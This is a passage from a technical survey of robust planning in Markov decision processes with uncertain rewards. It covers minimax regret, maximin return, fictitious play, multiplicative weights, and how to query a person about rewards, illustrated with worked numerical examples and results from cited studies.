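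### Adding constraints only when they matter

In work first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier avoid listing all the corners by generating constraints as they need them. Their method alternates between two problems. The master problem is the regret program with only the rewards found so far, and it gives a policy and a lower bound on minimax regret. The subproblem finds the reward in the full candidate set under which that policy has the most regret. If this regret equals the lower bound, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the planner adds the new reward to the master problem and repeats.

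In the running example with a box of rewards, A's reward can be anything from 0 to 10, B's can be anything from 0 to 8, and C's is always 5. Suppose the planner starts with A and no constraints.

| Round | Policy | Master's value | Largest regret | Reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 8 | A pays 0, B pays 8 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 10 | A pays 10, B pays 0 |
| 3 | 20% A, 80% C | 4 | 4 | None |

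The method stops after using two of the box's four corners. In Regan and Boutilier's tests with ten states and five actions, the gap between the two values also shrank quickly at first, so stopping early can give a good approximation. The subproblem took almost all the time because of its yes-or-no variables.

They relaxed these variables for a larger problem, in which a controller divides three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The problem has 90 states and 10 actions, and each computation took less than three seconds. But the relaxed subproblem may miss the worst reward, so the stopping test can pass too early. The master problem's value is still a lower bound on minimax regret, but the largest regret found may be lower than the policy's true maximum regret.

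The regret solutions also guided questions to the user about individual rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 107 of the 900 state-action pairs on average.

For return, Regan and Boutilier used a variant of the Double Oracle algorithm of Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum. The planner and the adversary each keep a short list of strategies. The algorithm solves the matrix game between the lists, then adds to each player's list a best reply to the other's solution. It stops when neither player can improve.

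In the shifted example, suppose the planner's list has grown to A and B and the adversary's to r1 and r2. The game restricted to these lists has a value of 6.11, and the adversary's prior puts probability 4/9 on r1. The best reply to this prior is C, which returns 6.67, so the planner adds C. The next game gives the exact value of 6.5, and neither side has anything to add.

### Listing the nondominated policies

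A policy is nondominated in Regan and Boutilier's sense if it is optimal for at least one candidate reward. A policy's largest regret is always relative to a nondominated policy. If the planner has a list of all nondominated policies, it can replace the hard subproblem with one small linear program per listed policy. Each program finds the reward under which the listed policy most outperforms the current one. On random MDPs with five actions and three to seven states, this took about a tenth of the time of the original method.

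The procedure for building the list of policies starts with one that is optimal for an arbitrary candidate reward. For each listed policy, state and action, it checks whether taking that action once in that state, and otherwise following the policy, would beat every listed policy under some candidate reward. If so, it adds the optimal policy for that reward. The list is complete when no such change passes the check.

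The length of the list depends mostly on the number of unknown reward parameters. In one test, each of the 64 states had six yes-or-no attributes, and the reward was a sum of terms that each depended on one attribute.

| Attributes that affect the reward | Unknown reward parameters | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
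| 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

With two relevant attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies only from 3.5 to 11. But when the reward for every state and action can vary independently, even a tiny MDP can have a huge number of policies.

Oh and Kim (2012) list the nondominated policies faster in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of the candidate set, and together these regions cover the set. The algorithm computes the boundaries of one region, crosses each boundary to find the neighbouring policy, and continues until it finds no new ones. Its running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies, and Oh and Kim report that it is orders of magnitude faster than the earlier method.

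A partial list of policies is often enough. Let ε be the most by which the best listed policy falls short of the optimal policy for any candidate. Regan and Boutilier prove that the policy computed from the partial list has a largest regret within 2ε of the minimum. This bound can be tightened to ε, because the policy's largest regret against the partial list is no higher than the true minimax regret, and replacing the partial list with the full one raises the policy's largest regret by at most ε.

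With six reward parameters, the relative error in minimax regret fell below 2% after 300 policies for 128 states and after 500 for 256 states. Finding those 500 policies took just under two hours, but the planner only has to do this once. Each later regret computation took less than half a second.

The method did not provide ε. Regan and Boutilier obtain it in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* by building the list differently. Within the region of rewards where one listed policy is the best on the list, the shortfall is convex in the reward, so it is largest at a corner of the region. Their algorithm solves an ordinary MDP at each of these corners and adds the policy for the corner with the largest shortfall. The largest shortfall that remains is ε.

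One test of this method used a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The model had 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 unknown reward parameters, which a caregiver would have to supply. To compute regret in under a second, the system kept fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. When this list was fixed, the bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its initial level after about 40 questions. The system found the optimal policy after about 60 questions when it used the ten seconds assumed for each answer to discard policies that were no longer relevant and add new ones.

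### Preparing several policies

Sometimes the planner will learn the true reward shortly before acting but can prepare only a few policies, perhaps because each one needs approval or training. In the running example, preparing both A and B gives zero regret. Lutz and colleagues study this problem for finite lists of MDPs. Their algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to divide the MDPs into k groups and over the deterministic policy to use for each group.

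In every benchmark, the largest reduction in regret came from adding a second policy. Two policies eliminated regret in a power-management problem and a maze with hidden holes. On a maintenance problem with two policies, KAPS proved its solution optimal within about 100 seconds in every test, including series with up to 501 states and up to 100 MDPs. With a single policy and a five-minute limit, it proved optimality on nine of 13 problems, compared with three for an earlier exact method.

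Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for one policy. This does not contradict the linear program above, because their policies must be deterministic and their MDPs can have different transitions. The proof uses the differences in transitions to encode a logic puzzle, so a policy has zero regret only if it solves the puzzle. If only the rewards differ and the policies can randomise, each group needs one linear program, and only the division into groups requires a combinatorial search.

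Engelen and colleagues give an example with an unknown slip level between 0 and 1 and nine possible calibrations of an actuator. The best single calibration has a maximum regret of 1/4. Preparing three calibrations reduces this to 1/16, and preparing five reduces it to 1/64. These figures assume that the agent uses the best calibration it has prepared. If it has to find that one by trial, the trials add to its regret.

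### Multiplicative weights

When the MDP is too large for a linear program but an ordinary planning algorithm can still solve it, the planner can run that algorithm repeatedly. Syed and Schapire adapt a method by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire that keeps a weight for each feature of the reward. The version without an expert works for any list of k candidate rewards if the planner first rescales them all by the same factor, so that every reward lies between −1 and 1. Using a different factor for each candidate would change the minimax policy. The algorithm runs as follows.

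1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their total to get a prior.
3. Find an optimal policy π for the mean reward under this prior.
4. Compute J(π, rᵢ) for every candidate.
5. Multiply candidate i's weight by β raised to the power [(1 − γ) J(π, rᵢ) + 2]/4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are T policies, then return the mixed policy that draws one of the T policies with equal probability.

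β is 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)). Because β is less than 1, candidates under which the policy does well lose more weight, and the next policy has to do better under the others. The steps are small. In the shifted example with returns divided by 11 and T = 100, choosing C in the first round moves the probability of r1 only from 0.5 to 0.502.

If every step is exact, the mixed policy's lowest return is within ε of the best possible when

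T ≥ 9 ln k / [2(ε′(1 − γ))²], with ε′ = ε/3.

For ten candidates, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and returns between −10 and 10, this gives about 9,300 rounds. Increasing the number of candidates to a thousand only triples the number of rounds, but halving ε quadruples it.

Errors in planning and evaluation reduce ε′. If each policy is within ε_P of optimal and each estimated return is within ε_F of the true value, Syed and Schapire replace ε in the formula for ε′ with ε − 2ε_F − ε_P. If 2ε_F + ε_P is at least ε, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many rounds the algorithm runs.

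The output is the mixture because the weights control only average performance. Let πₜ be the policy in round t and r̄ₜ the mean reward to which it replied. The update ensures that the averaged prior mean of the returns is almost as low as the adversary could have made it by choosing one candidate for all T rounds. Hence

minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ J(πₜ, rᵢ) ≥ (1/T) Σₜ V*(r̄ₜ) − error ≥ v − error,

where v is the value of the game. The last step holds because the best reply to any prior earns at least v. No such inequality holds for a single round's policy. Since V* is convex, the average of the priors is also close to least favourable.

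Syed and Schapire remark that if the user wants one stationary policy, at least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee. This is true under the true reward, but the planner doesn't know that reward and so cannot tell which policy it is. In the shifted example, A earns more than 6.5 under r1 and C does under r2, but neither guarantees 6.5. The planner can instead average the policies' occupancy measures and use the stationary randomised policy that produces the average. This policy has the same return as the mixture under every candidate reward.

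Androulakis and Dimitrakakis put the weights on the policies instead, and let the adversary reply with a prior. With N policies and K rounds, the planner's average loss relative to the best fixed mixture is at most 2√(ln N / K), plus any error from estimating returns by simulation. This bound grows slowly with N, but the algorithm must update all N weights in every round. They concluded in 2014 that there did not appear to be a useful procedure for larger problems. Syed and Schapire's version avoids this difficulty for uncertain rewards, because ordinary planning finds the best reply without listing the policies.

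### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each side replies to the average of the other side's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to a solution in any finite zero-sum game. Eysenbach and colleagues use the method to find a least favourable prior with reinforcement learning. In each round, they train a Bayes policy for the average of the past priors, then choose the prior worst for the average of the policies so far.

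The table shows this for the shifted example, in which A returns 10 and 3, B returns 0 and 11, and C returns 5 and 8. The planner starts from an even prior and chooses C whenever C ties for best.

| Round | Planner's choice | Averaged policy's returns under r1 and r2 | Adversary's reply | Averaged probability of r1 | Averaged policy's lowest return | Return of the best reply to the averaged prior |
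|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5, 8 | r1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | A | 7.5, 5.5 | r2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | C | 6.67, 6.33 | r2 | 0.33 | 6.33 | 7.33 |
| 4 | B | 5, 7.5 | r1 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | C | 5, 7.6 | r1 | 0.6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 10 | C | 6.5, 6.3 | r2 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

After ten rounds, the averaged policy is 40% A, 10% B and 50% C, and it guarantees 6.3 out of a possible 6.5. Eysenbach and colleagues instead finish by training a new Bayes policy for the averaged prior. At a probability of 0.4, that policy is C, which guarantees only 5. In rounds 2 and 4 the averaged prior is exactly least favourable, but stopping there could still produce A, which guarantees 3. This last step is safe only if the best reply is unique or the planner breaks ties correctly.

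Returning the averaged policy would avoid this problem but would require keeping the old policies. Eysenbach and colleagues store only the policies' returns, which are enough to choose the next prior.

Training a policy from scratch in every round takes a lot of compute, so they also give a faster version in which a single neural network takes the prior as an additional input and learns from data collected in earlier rounds. As printed, this version chooses each new prior against the latest policy instead of the average one, so Robinson's theorem does not apply. If r2 in the original example is multiplied by 10, the policy can alternate between A and B while the prior alternates between r2 and r1. The average probability of r1 then tends to ½, but the least favourable prior gives r1 a probability of 10/11.

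On the navigation task with nine zones, which has 18 candidate rewards, the faster version quickly found a policy with the highest worst-case return for the simulated point. A baseline that always trained against the latest worst reward never converged.

Neither method solved the task for a simulated car, which is harder to steer. Training the car on an ordinary mean reward had not reliably brought it to the goal either. This suggests that the problem was in the planner rather than the search for a prior, since every method of this kind needs the planner to find good replies. The experiments therefore support the method on one simple task.

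Even with exact replies, the general guarantees on convergence speed are weak. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the time to converge can grow exponentially with the number of deterministic strategies, which is extremely large for neural networks.

### Checking a proposed solution

Whatever method produced them, a policy π and a prior p come with two bounds on the value of the game:

minᵢ J(π, rᵢ) ≤ v ≤ V*(r̄(p)).

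The first holds because v is the highest guarantee that any policy provides, and the second because the best reply to any prior earns at least v. The difference between the two ends, called the gap, bounds both how far the policy's guarantee falls short of v and how far the prior is from least favourable. If the gap is zero, the policy and prior form a saddle point.

For regret, the bounds are

Σ pᵢ V*(rᵢ) − V*(r̄(p)) ≤ minimax regret ≤ maxᵢ [V*(rᵢ) − J(π, rᵢ)].

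When the list of candidate rewards is finite, the check for return requires evaluating the policy once per candidate and solving one ordinary planning problem. The check for regret also requires the best return under each candidate.

The last two columns of the fictitious-play table give the bounds on return. The gap between them is 0.5 after ten rounds, and it does not shrink steadily. However, the planner can combine the best policy and the best prior found in any round. The averaged policy from round 3 guarantees 6.33, and the averaged prior from round 2 shows that no policy can guarantee more than 6.5, which leaves a gap of 0.17.

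The upper bound has to come from a true best reply to the prior. Suppose the planning algorithm picks B, which returns 5.5 under the even prior, and misses A and C, which each return 6.5. If the proposed policy is C, with a guarantee of 5, the gap appears to be 0.5, but the policy is 1.5 short of the best guarantee.

An approximate value function can give a safe bound instead. If V satisfies

r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ≤ V(s) + η

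for every state and action, then V*(r̄) is at most Σ d(s) V(s) + η/(1 − γ). This follows from the dual program, because adding η/(1 − γ) to V in every state satisfies all its constraints. For a neural network in a large environment, the planner usually cannot check every state, so a small measured gap is evidence of a good solution but not proof.

### Signs that the computation has failed

If the policy and the worst reward keep repeating the same sequence, the planner is probably optimising against only the latest reward. For the bandit with 21 arms, Eysenbach and colleagues describe a planner that starts at arm 0, is given the reward for goal 20, moves to arm 20, is given the reward for goal 0, and continues this way forever. In the shifted example, the planner alternates between A and B and never tries C. Averaging the policies afterwards does not fix this, because an even mixture of A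 and B guarantees only 5.

A gap that stops shrinking may mean that the planner's policies are too limited. If only deterministic policies are allowed in the shifted example, the best guarantee is 5, from C, while no prior brings the upper bound below 6.5. More computation cannot close this gap of 1.5. A proof of optimality from a method such as KAPS shows only that no other deterministic policy that ignores the past does better.

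A poor return under a single known reward suggests that the planning algorithm is at fault. Testing the algorithm on each candidate reward separately, and on a few mean rewards, takes less computation than running the whole minimax method. In the car experiment, this test would have revealed the problem before any search for a prior.

### Choosing among several minimax policies

Even an exact solution can be worse than necessary. Suppose one option yields 3 and 10 under two candidate reward functions, and another yields 3 and 4. Both guarantee 3, so the linear program may return either option or any lottery between them, although the first is just as good under the first candidate and much better under the second.

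Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for uncertain transitions. In their example, one action leads to a rewarding state with an unknown probability between 0 and ½, and another does so with twice that probability. In the worst case the probability is zero and both actions are useless, so every policy is worst-case optimal. In every other case, always choosing the second action is strictly best. They therefore look for a worst-case optimal policy such that no other policy does at least as well under all possible transition probabilities and better under some. When the uncertainty is independent between states, they can find one with little extra computation.

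For a finite list of rewards, a second linear program is enough. Once the planner knows the best guarantee v, it solves

maximise Σ wᵢ ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩
subject to ⟨μ, rᵢ⟩ ≥ v for every i, where μ is an occupancy measure,

with any positive weights wᵢ. No policy can dominate the solution, because a dominating policy would also satisfy the constraints and would have a higher weighted return. For minimax regret, the planner replaces the constraints with the condition that regret under each candidate is at most the minimax value. A planner with some confidence in a prior can use its probabilities as the weights, and so get the best average return available without weakening the guarantee.

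We can tell from the least favourable prior when this second step might help. Every maximin policy returns exactly v under each candidate that has positive probability in some least favourable prior, so a dominating policy can do better only under the remaining candidates. If one least favourable prior gives every candidate positive probability, as in the shifted example, no maximin policy dominates another and the second program is unnecessary.

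## When the agent can learn about the reward while acting

An agent that sees the rewards it collects, or can ask someone about them, can change its behaviour as evidence comes in. The Bayes policy then depends on more than the mean reward, and the least favourable prior may differ from the one for an agent that can't learn. After seeing some evidence, a worst-case planner may also find that its original plan no longer looks sensible.

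### Why the mean reward is no longer enough

An agent that sees its rewards can behave differently under different candidates, so a single policy has a separate occupancy measure μᵢ for each candidate rᵢ. Its average return is

Σ pᵢ ⟨μᵢ, rᵢ⟩,

and the planner can no longer take one μ out of the sum and replace the candidates with their mean.

Suppose the agent in the running example chooses among A, B and C at every step, with γ = 0.9, and sees each reward exactly. C yields 5 under both candidates, so the agent learns nothing from choosing it. Trying A or B once reveals which candidate is true, because A yields 10 or 0 and B yields 0 or 8 under r1 and r2 respectively. If r1 and r2 are equally likely, an agent that cannot see rewards earns at most 50 on average. An agent that can see them might try A once, then stay with A if it gets 10 or switch to B if it gets 0. It earns 100 under r1 and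 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72 under r2, which averages 86.

The prior that puts probability 1 on r3 (values 5, 4 and 5) has the same mean reward, but under it the agent has nothing to learn and earns 50.

An agent that knew the true reward from the start would average 90 under the even split, 40 more than an agent that never sees rewards. Seeing rewards while acting recovers 36 of that 40. The other 4 is the average loss from trying A first, which gives up 8 if r2 is true.

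Observation also changes both worst-case solutions.

| | Rewards unseen | Rewards seen |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin policy | Always C | Try B first, then keep the better option |
| Guaranteed return | 50 | 80 |
| Least favourable probability of r1, for return | 3/8 to 1/2 | 0 |
| Minimax-regret policy | 20% A, 80% C | Try A first with probability 5/9, otherwise B |
| Largest regret | 40 | 4.44 |
| Least favourable probability of r1, for regret | 1/2 | 4/9 |

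The maximin planner tries B first because the maximum return is lower under r2 than under r1. Trying B first earns that maximum of 80 under r2, and under r1 it wastes one step and earns 90. The minimax-regret planner compares the loss of 8 from trying A first under r2 with the loss of 10 from trying B first under r1. Neither planner ever chooses C, which was the safe option when the agent could not learn.

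### One observation in a two-reward problem

Grand-Clément works out the gain for the earlier problem with two actions that each pay 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other. Without observation, tossing a coin at every step guarantees

1 / (2(1 − γ)).

If the agent sees its rewards, it needs to toss the coin only once. A first reward of 1 means that it should repeat the action, and a first reward of 0 means that it should switch. It earns ½ on average in the first step and 1 in every later step, so it guarantees

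½ + γ / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the two guarantees are 5 and 9.5. No policy can guarantee more than 9.5, because under an even prior either action has an expected reward of ½ in the first step, and the reward in each later step is at most 1. At γ = 0 later rewards have zero weight, so both guarantees are ½.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a policy with memory can do no better than a stationary one, because in that result the agent remembers only states and actions. If the agent also remembers rewards, the result holds for some candidate sets and fails for others.

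### Convex candidate sets

If the candidate set is closed, bounded and convex (every average of candidates is also a candidate), then observing rewards does not raise the maximin return. Grand-Clément derives this from the equality of max-min and min-max.

Let r\* be the candidate with the lowest optimal value, and let v = V\*(r\*). By the equality, some stationary policy guarantees v without observing anything. Now take any policy π that reacts to the rewards it sees. If the true reward is r\*, then π earns at most V\*(r\*), because even an agent that knew r\* from the start could not earn more. Hence

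min over r of J(π, r) ≤ J(π, r\*) ≤ V\*(r\*) = v.

The adversary can commit to r\*. The agent may well learn that r\* is the true reward, but knowing this does not help it.

This argument usually fails at its first step when the list of candidate rewards is finite, because the least favourable mean reward is not on the list. The adversary can produce that mean only by randomising over the candidates, and an agent that sees rewards can learn which candidate the adversary drew.

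In the two-action problem, adding all the averages produces a set in which the first action gives a reward of t and the second gives 1 − t, for any t from 0 to 1. This set includes the reward with t = ½, and the guarantee falls from 9.5 to 5. In the repeated version of the running example, adding the averages brings in the reward with values 5, 4 and 5, and the guarantee falls from 80 back to 50. The guarantee can fall because the return of a policy that reacts to rewards is not linear in the reward. Adding averages made no difference for an agent that cannot learn, since the return of a policy that ignores rewards is linear in the reward.

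A planner whose agent can learn must therefore decide whether averages of the candidate rewards are also real possibilities. The candidate set has two members if a passenger cares either only about speed or only about comfort, but it is convex if the passenger might weigh them in any proportion. Sets defined by a separate interval for each reward, or by linear inequalities, are always convex, so observation never improves their maximin guarantee.

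Learning can still be worthwhile when the guarantee stays the same. In the convex version of the two-action problem, suppose the agent tosses a coin once, then repeats its action if the reward was at least ½ and switches otherwise. At γ = 0.9 it earns

½ + 9 · max(t, 1 − t),

which is 5 at t = ½ and rises to 9.5 at either end. An agent that tosses a coin at every step earns 5 for every t. Both policies are maximin, but the learner does strictly better for every t except ½. A planner who searches only stationary policies, because one of them is maximin, will never find the learner's policy.

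### Regret falls even when the set is convex

An adversary who wants to cause regret has no such protection. In the convex two-action problem, an agent that tosses a coin at every step has a regret of 10 · max(t, 1 − t) − 5, which reaches 5. The learner's regret is max(t, 1 − t) − ½, which never exceeds ½. No policy can guarantee less than ½, because under an even prior on t = 0 and t = 1 every policy has an expected regret of ½ from the first step alone. Learning therefore cuts minimax regret from 5 to ½, but it does not raise the maximin return.

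The proof for return relied on a single bad reward under which knowing the reward doesn't help the agent. The agent has no regret under that reward, because no policy could have done better. To cause regret, the adversary must keep the agent unsure between rewards that call for different policies, so evidence that distinguishes those rewards is useful. Learning may still not reduce regret in some problems, because the agent may have no further chance to act, or the informative actions may lose more reward than the information gains.

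A statistical problem shows the same split between return and regret. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) describes a researcher who must decide whether to adopt a social programme whose benefit Δ could be anywhere in an interval around zero. The researcher has an unbiased estimate X₁ with standard error s₁ and can adopt the programme, reject it, or pay c for a second study with standard error s₂. Adoption might do harm and rejection always gives zero, so a researcher maximising worst-case return should never adopt the programme, whatever the data, and would waste money on a second study.

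Judged by minimax regret, the researcher should adopt if X₁/s₁ is at least some threshold τ, reject if it is at most −τ, and pay for the second study in between. After the second study, the researcher adopts if

(s₂²/s₁²) X₁ + X₂ ≥ 0,

which means that the average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, is not negative. The threshold depends only on s₂/s₁ and c/s₁, and it falls as the second study becomes more expensive. Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculate when τ equals 1.96, the conventional cut-off for statistical significance. An equally precise second study would have to cost just 0.15% of s₁, and a perfectly precise one about 7%. If the study costs more than that, the researcher should act on weaker evidence than convention requires.

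They also use the rule to calculate, for given data, the most the second study can cost and still be worthwhile. Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, each with a hypothetical $10 million rollout, this break-even cost had a median of about $3,500 and a mean of $310,000. At an actual cost of $500,000, the rule recommends a second study for only three programmes.

### Worst-case priors for agents that learn

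Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) prove in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* that, with finitely many candidates, states and actions, the regret game still has a value when policies react to random rewards. Finding the worst prior is harder than before, because the best reply to each prior is now a policy that learns.

When a bandit's arms are independent, the Gittins index makes it easier to find a Bayes policy. The planner computes this score for each arm from that arm's prior and record alone, and always pulling the arm with the highest score is a Bayes policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the index in their experiment on a bandit with two arms that each pay 1 or 0. They first fixed one arm's prior and varied the other's. According to their conference poster, the fixed priors were Beta(1, 1), Beta(4, 2) and Beta(2, 4),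 whose means are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3.

The Bayes policy's average regret was high when the two priors had similar means, and seemed to peak when the priors were identical. This makes sense because when the means differ, the arm that looks better in advance usually is better. Priors with smaller parameters, which carry less information, also tended to produce more regret.

The parameters of the worst prior (about 0.8 for each arm at γ = 0.9) are small but not close to zero, because regret is lower at both extremes. As the parameters approach zero, each arm gives a reward either always or never. One pull then shows which arm to use, and the agent loses one step's reward only if the first arm never gives one and the second always does. This has probability ¼, so the average regret is 0.25. If the parameters are very large, both arms give a reward about half the time and regret is close to zero.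 Under the uniform prior, any policy has an average regret of at least 0.31 over the first three steps alone. Under the worst prior, the arms differ enough for the choice to matter, but the agent needs many pulls to tell which is better.

In their other two experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues made the rewards known and the transitions unknown, so the results apply to reward uncertainty only by analogy. One used small random MDPs with five time steps. They tested exact Bayes policies and posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one MDP from its current belief at the start of each episode and acts optimally for it. If the first of two MDPs has probability p, each of the two possible mistakes has probability p(1 − p), so the agent's average regret is proportional to p(1 − p). Unlike the Bayes policy, posterior sampling ignores how much regret each mistake would cause.

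The uniform prior is a poor guide in the repeated running example, as it was in the five sets of 16 random MDPs. Under a uniform prior, trying A first has an average regret of 4 and trying B first has an average regret of 5. The Bayes planner therefore always tries A first, and its largest regret is 8, compared with 4.44 for the minimax-regret planner.

The last experiment used an infinite set of MDPs, each with five states, two actions and 1,000 time steps. Kleine Buening and colleagues adjusted the policy and the prior together by gradient steps, then compared the approximate minimax policy with the best policies found for the uniform prior and for the approximate worst prior. They evaluated all three on six priors, including the uniform one, the approximate worst one, and one that puts all its probability on Chain, a standard test problem. The minimax policy was the most robust across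 the six. This does not guarantee its worst-case performance over all priors, because they do not know whether the game has a value and the method may stop at a poor solution.

### Replanning after the evidence arrives

A Bayes planner who decides in advance how to act after every possible observation has no reason to change the plan later, because updating the prior and planning again would give the same actions, apart from ties. A minimax planner has no prior to update, so it is less clear what planning again would mean.

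Return to the one-step running example and suppose that, before choosing, the agent receives a signal that names the true reward correctly with probability 0.9. The best plan for worst-case return is to choose B if the signal names r2. If it names r1, the agent chooses A with probability 64% and C with probability 36%. The expected return is

0.9 × (0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 5) = 7.38 under r1, and
0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (0.36 × 5) = 7.38 under r2.

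Now suppose the signal indicates r1. The planner could update every possible prior and choose the action with the best worst case over the updated priors. But a prior that puts all its probability on r2 is unchanged by the signal, and the updated set still contains every distribution over r1 and r2. The planner would choose C whatever the signal, and would be guaranteed only 5. Lim and Park point out that the planner learns nothing this way whenever the evidence is possible under every candidate. If the evidence is impossible under some candidate, a prior that puts all its probability on that candidate cannot be updated. The planner can then rule out the candidate, as the learner in the two-action problem does after its first reward.

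The alternative is to update only the least favourable prior. Lim and Park prove that, after any observation with positive probability under the least favourable prior, the action in a minimax plan is a best reply to the updated prior. With continuous data, exceptions may occur with probability zero. The result holds for both return and regret. The proof is the usual one for Bayes plans. If another action were better after some observation, switching to it there would raise the plan's expected return under the least favourable prior, which is impossible because the plan is already a best reply to that prior.

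In the example, the least favourable prior gives r1 a probability of just 0.1. If the signal names r1, the updated probability is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = ½.

When the updated prior is ½, A and C both return 5 on average. The planned lottery between them is therefore a best reply, but choosing A alone or C alone does equally well.

The updated prior is also a strange belief to act on, since a planner who started with no opinion and then received a 90% reliable signal for r1 would hardly consider the two rewards equally likely. The least favourable prior comes from the decision problem and does not describe what anyone believes. Lim and Park suggest using it as a test, because a planner whose updated prior looks unreasonable given the data will probably not stick to the plan unless something enforces it.

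Their main example is a choice between two medical treatments, where the data come from a trial that assigned patients by fair coin tosses. The old treatment succeeded in 550 of 1,000 patients, or 55%, and the new one in 99 of 100. Almost anyone would choose the new treatment. The minimax-regret rule, which Jörg Stoye derived in 2009, compares

100 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 49 with 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 50,

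and chooses the old one. The rule counts a success of one treatment and a failure of the other as equal evidence. Here 99 successes and 450 failures favour the new treatment, 549 results in all, against 551 for the old.

Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior in this problem assigns probability 1 to the success rates differing by one particular amount, about 0.023 for a trial of this size, so no data can change that belief. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019, so the belief that would justify the old treatment is absurd.

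The example is also extreme because fair coin tosses would almost never split 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100, which is 27 standard deviations from an even split. But the conflict can arise without such uneven groups. In simulations with 1,000 patients and independent assignment, Lim and Park found a non-negligible probability that the minimax-regret rule would choose the old treatment while a conventional 5% test favoured the new one, mostly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

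They find a similar conflict when a planner combines two studies from different places. The effect in the target population may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study's population, and by up to 1 from the effect in the second study's population. Both estimates have a standard error of 1. Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner uses only the sign of the second estimate. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the planner therefore rejects the policy, although a conservative calculation from the first study alone puts the target effect at 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04 or more.

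Updating works more smoothly when the researcher can choose whether to run a second study. Epanomeritakis and Viviano show that their rule remains optimal after the first study if the researcher updates any least favourable prior. It also minimises the worst expected regret over the set of updated least favourable priors. But these priors depend on the cost of the second study, so two researchers with the same data and different costs may have to update different priors. Epanomeritakis and Viviano therefore needed a separate proof that a higher cost always lowers the threshold. They justify the rule mainly as a commitment, since drug regulators and funding agencies often publish their approval rules before they see the data.

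For planners who cannot commit, Lim and Park propose criteria that build the later decision into the original plan. The planner decides in advance which set of beliefs to use after each possible observation, such as all beliefs confined to a confidence region. It then finds each plan's worst case within each set, averages these worst cases over the observations, and chooses the plan with the best average. This requires probabilities for the observations but not for the candidates. If the planner can choose a separate action for each observation, those probabilities do not affect the choice, provided they are all positive.

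In the signal example, suppose the planner considers only the reward that the signal indicates. It then chooses A after one signal and B after the other, and has no reason to change this plan later. The plan returns 9 under r1 and 7.2 under r2. Its guarantee over the original candidates is therefore 7.2 instead of 7.38, so consistency lowers the guarantee only slightly here. The loss could be much larger if the sets of rewards the planner considers often left out the true one.

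### Asking a person about the reward

An agent that learns from its own rewards has to try an action to find out what reward it gives, but a person can answer questions about any state and action before the agent acts. Regan and Boutilier note that this removes the usual trade-off between exploring and collecting reward, and leaves only the burden on the person. Each answer to one of their yes-or-no questions raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound on one reward. The planner can avoid asking for numbers directly by asking the person to choose between an outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse outcome.

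The minimax-regret solution helps the planner to choose the question. If the current policy has occupancy measure μ and the policy that most outperforms it has occupancy measure μ′, the largest regret is

⟨μ′ − μ, r⟩

for the adversary's reward r. A change of d in r(s, a) changes this by d · (μ′(s, a) − μ(s, a)). A wide interval therefore does not affect this comparison if neither policy visits the state and action concerned. Regan and Boutilier use these visit frequencies to direct the questions towards rewards that could reduce minimax regret, and an approximate solution is good enough for the purpose.

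In the one-step running example with a box of rewards, A gives a reward between 0 and 10, B gives between 0 and 8, and C always gives 5. Suppose r1 is the true reward and the planner asks about the midpoint of an interval each time.

| Question | Answer | Minimax-regret policy afterwards | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 20% A, 80% C | 4 |
| Does A pay at least 5? | Yes | 77% A, 23% B | 2.31 |
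| Does B pay at least 4? | No | A | 0 |

After two answers the planner knows that A is optimal, although A's reward could still be anything from 5 to 10. If r2 is true instead, the same method takes three questions: whether A's reward is at least 5, whether B's is at least 4, and whether B's is at least 6. Midpoints are convenient thresholds but not always the best ones. Here, asking whether B's reward is at least 5, which is C's reward, would have shown which option is optimal at the second question.

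Regan and Boutilier's larger tests also required a modest number of questions. The random problems took fewer than two yes-or-no answers per unknown reward on average, and in the server problem the person could ignore about 793 of the 900 state-action pairs.

Maximin return is less useful for choosing questions when the candidate reward functions form a box, because the maximin policy then depends only on the lower bounds. A "no" answer reduces an upper bound, so it changes neither the policy nor its guarantee. In the example, learning that B's reward is less than 4 rules B out but leaves the maximin guarantee unchanged.

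Minimax regret also gives the planner a rule for when to stop asking questions. Further answers can reduce regret by at most its current maximum, so the planner should act once that maximum is less than the reward lost by asking another question. This assumes that the person answers correctly. A wrong answer can remove the true reward from the candidate set, and the policy's actual regret may then be far above the computed bound.

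## Criteria between the worst case and the average

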